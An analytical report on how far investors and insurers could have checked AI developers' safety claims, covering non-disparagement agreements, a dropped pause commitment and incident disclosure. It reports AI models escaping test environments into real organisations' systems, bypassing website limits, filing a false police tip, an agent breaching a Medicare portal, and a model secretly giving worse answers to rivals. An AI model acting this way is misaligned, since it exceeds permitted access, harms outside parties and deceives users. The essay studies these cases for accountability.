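OpenAI's former staff could have told investors about the shortage, but many had signed agreements not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper revealed these agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024. They had no end date and barred people from disclosing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

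The safety claim in this case was mostly implied. When few former employees criticise a company, outsiders tend to assume there is little to criticise.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to do so. The documents show that the power had existed for at least 13 months, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

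Such agreements can make an investor's interviews almost worthless. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem, and calls ten former employees, three of whom would know about the problem if it existed. Each of the three would mention it half the time if free to speak, but only 5% of the time under a secret agreement.

| | Free to speak | Secret agreement |
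|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one mentions a real problem | 88% | 14% |
| Chance of a problem if nobody mentions one | 5% | 27% |

With the agreement in place, ten reassuring calls barely change the investor's estimate. An investor who doesn't know about the agreement would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen to 5%.

Investors can easily avoid this mistake by asking for the company's standard exit agreement before making any calls, and by asking the company for written releases for the people they plan to interview. Some of OpenAI's investors may have read the agreement in a data room, but none is known to have complained before Vox published its story.

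Anthropic faced a similar complaint within weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign secret agreements not to criticize the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put such terms in its severance agreements but had never tied them to shares that employees had already earned. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Critics disputed the word "unclear", citing former employees who said the secrecy clauses had been explicit.

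The difference over shares matters because severance pay is usually worth far less than years of accumulated stock. But both companies dropped their terms only in the weeks around the Vox report, so an investor who called former Anthropic staff in 2023 would have had the same reason to distrust their silence. Anthropic now lets current employees anonymously report breaches of its safety framework, but the reports stay inside the company, so investors learn of them only if Anthropic shares them.

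### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay written after Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, quotes a passage saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards.

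Investors could read the whole policy, including a clause that let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. But they might have heard a firmer promise in conversation. According to the essay, one longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

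Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, about 29 months after making it. It had announced a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February. Anyone who read the framework just before that announcement would not have known that the commitment would be removed about two weeks later, unless Anthropic had told them privately.

The new version replaces the pause with regular Risk Reports, outside review in some cases, and safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new framework similarly argues that if a careful developer stops alone, it leaves the frontier to those with the weakest protections.

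GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also warned that other developers that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now drop their own commitments.

The essay replies that Anthropic's defence describes the problem without solving it. A company that has just taken $30 billion from investors who expect rapid growth would find it very hard to stop, so the promise was likely to fail when it mattered. The essay adds that a prediction market's probability of Anthropic ever pausing had fallen from roughly a third to about 2%, dropping with each revision of the policy.

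Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to pause alone, but it applied almost as well in 2023, when the company also had competitors. The critics probably exaggerate how far Anthropic's contracts prevent a pause, because a developer that stops training a new model can still use its computing power to sell access to the old ones.

The promise required Anthropic to act only if its safeguards fell behind, so investors couldn't have tested beforehand whether the company would keep it. Suppose an investor puts the chance that a developer would pause when required at 50%, and the chance that the conditions for pausing arise at 5% a year. There is an 88% chance that those conditions never arise over 29 months, and if they don't, the investor has no reason to change the 50% estimate.

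The developer usually decides whether the conditions have arisen. It can conclude that its safeguards are adequate, or rewrite the policy first, without openly breaking its commitment.

An investor can check whether the developer is prepared to keep such a promise. The company's records might show a written plan for stopping a training run, contracts that let it postpone purchases of computing power, and an outside evaluator with the authority to decide when the conditions are met. None of this proves that the company would stop, but stopping would be much harder without any of it.

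Anthropic published the removal, but an investor could easily have missed its importance. In its list of safety commitments, as of July 2026, Anthropic said only that it had updated the framework in February "to reflect our current understanding of AI". No investor is known to have objected. By late May investors had put in another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion, although SaferAI had already marked down the framework twice.

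### Anthropic's models on real systems

The same list includes this claim about Anthropic's models: "Before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks." Anthropic last updated the list on 23 July 2026. On the same day, it began to investigate whether the tests had harmed anyone.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error by Anthropic and an outside partner had left them connected. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found the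 incidents on 24 July, notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

Investors couldn't see this from outside, and even the two victim organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't detected it. Organisations don't make claims for intrusions they don't know about, so an insurer that estimated the danger from its claims records would have counted no incidents.

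An audit might also have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 5,000 runs at random would have had an 81% chance of seeing none of the six. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker and would probably have exposed the error.

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a set of test runs that its original search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

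It also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After studying them more closely, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

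For investors, the most important admission was that Anthropic's pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so a careful reader could have known about the tendency but not how serious it was. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two measures the company has since added: an exercise of this kind, and a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

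These changes haven't removed the problem. In a simulated version of one incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model originally involved. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation.

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time on ordinary websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that its models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions, and that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. On 18 July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked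 the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

These cases don't contradict the result of the larger search, because Anthropic was looking for incidents as severe as the break-ins. But an investor who read only that result might have thought the models had behaved well everywhere else. No investor or insurer is known to have prompted any of these searches or asked for changes afterwards. The prospectus listed the break-ins among the company's risks, and investors still bought all the shares on offer.

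### The Medicare portal and claims of prompt reporting

OpenAI published a policy in 2025 on telling other organisations about security flaws it finds in their software. The company promised to cooperate but set no fixed deadline. An investor could have read the policy and asked how long OpenAI took in practice.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November:

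| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

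Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). That might justify sending the details later, but not waiting 29 days to report that a flaw existed, since the agency couldn't repair it without knowing about it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and accepts that it should have handled its response better.

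At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised that the company would in future notify affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information. OpenAI was also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*).

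In July, Anthropic notified the organisations three days after finding the incidents, which supports Orr's claim. But it had taken at least 12 weeks to find the earliest one. It also contacted the Philadelphia police about the July tip the day after Orr spoke. Both companies were therefore describing only the delay between discovery and notice. Most of OpenAI's delay came before discovery, and California's 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents also starts at discovery.

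A promise to report quickly after discovery can even favour a developer that rarely looks for incidents. Investors and insurers should therefore ask when each incident happened, when the company found it and when it told those affected. They can check the last date against the recipient's own records, as the Australian documents allow for the Medicare breach.

An investor with a right to see OpenAI's incident logs might have found the breach by mid-August, before the government knew of it. OpenAI's banks had reason to ask for the logs too, because the company had filed a confidential draft prospectus in June. Many liability policies require policyholders to report events that could lead to a claim, so an insurer may also have known. There is no public sign that any investor, bank or insurer learned of the breach early or pressed OpenAI to report it.

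### Who revealed the truth

| Claim | What an investor or insurer could have seen | What emerged | Who revealed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will give a safety team 20% of its secured computing power | A vague public pledge | The team reportedly never came close to 20% | Current or former staff, through a journalist | 10½ months |
| Former OpenAI staff have little to criticise (implied) | The exit agreement, if they asked for it | Many had signed secret agreements not to criticise | Former staff, through a journalist | At least 13 months |
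| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | The framework, including its escape clause | Anthropic removed the commitment | The company | 29 months |
| Anthropic's pre-release testing identifies risks | System cards describing milder behaviour | Models had acted on real outside systems, and audits gave no warning | The company | 3 to 4 months for the earliest incident in the first disclosure |
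| OpenAI reports security flaws responsibly | A policy without a fixed deadline | It told Australia 29 days or more after finding the breach | The company told the government, which told the public | 97 days |

The company was the original source in three cases. Staff were the source in the other two, and journalists published their accounts. No outside researcher or financial party was the original source in any case, though Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR. No financial party is known to have made a developer correct a claim.

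Outside researchers can work much faster when the evidence is public. In June 2026 the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would secretly give worse answers if it judged that someone was using it to build a rival's frontier system. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that researchers found the passage within hours, and that Anthropic made the restriction visible to users about a day later.

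Five cases are too few to show that investors and insurers never uncover false claims. Even if they uncovered 45% of them, a random sample of five would have a 5% chance of including none that they had uncovered. This sample also isn't random, because it includes only cases that became public. An investor who found a false claim during due diligence would usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, and might simply have declined to invest.
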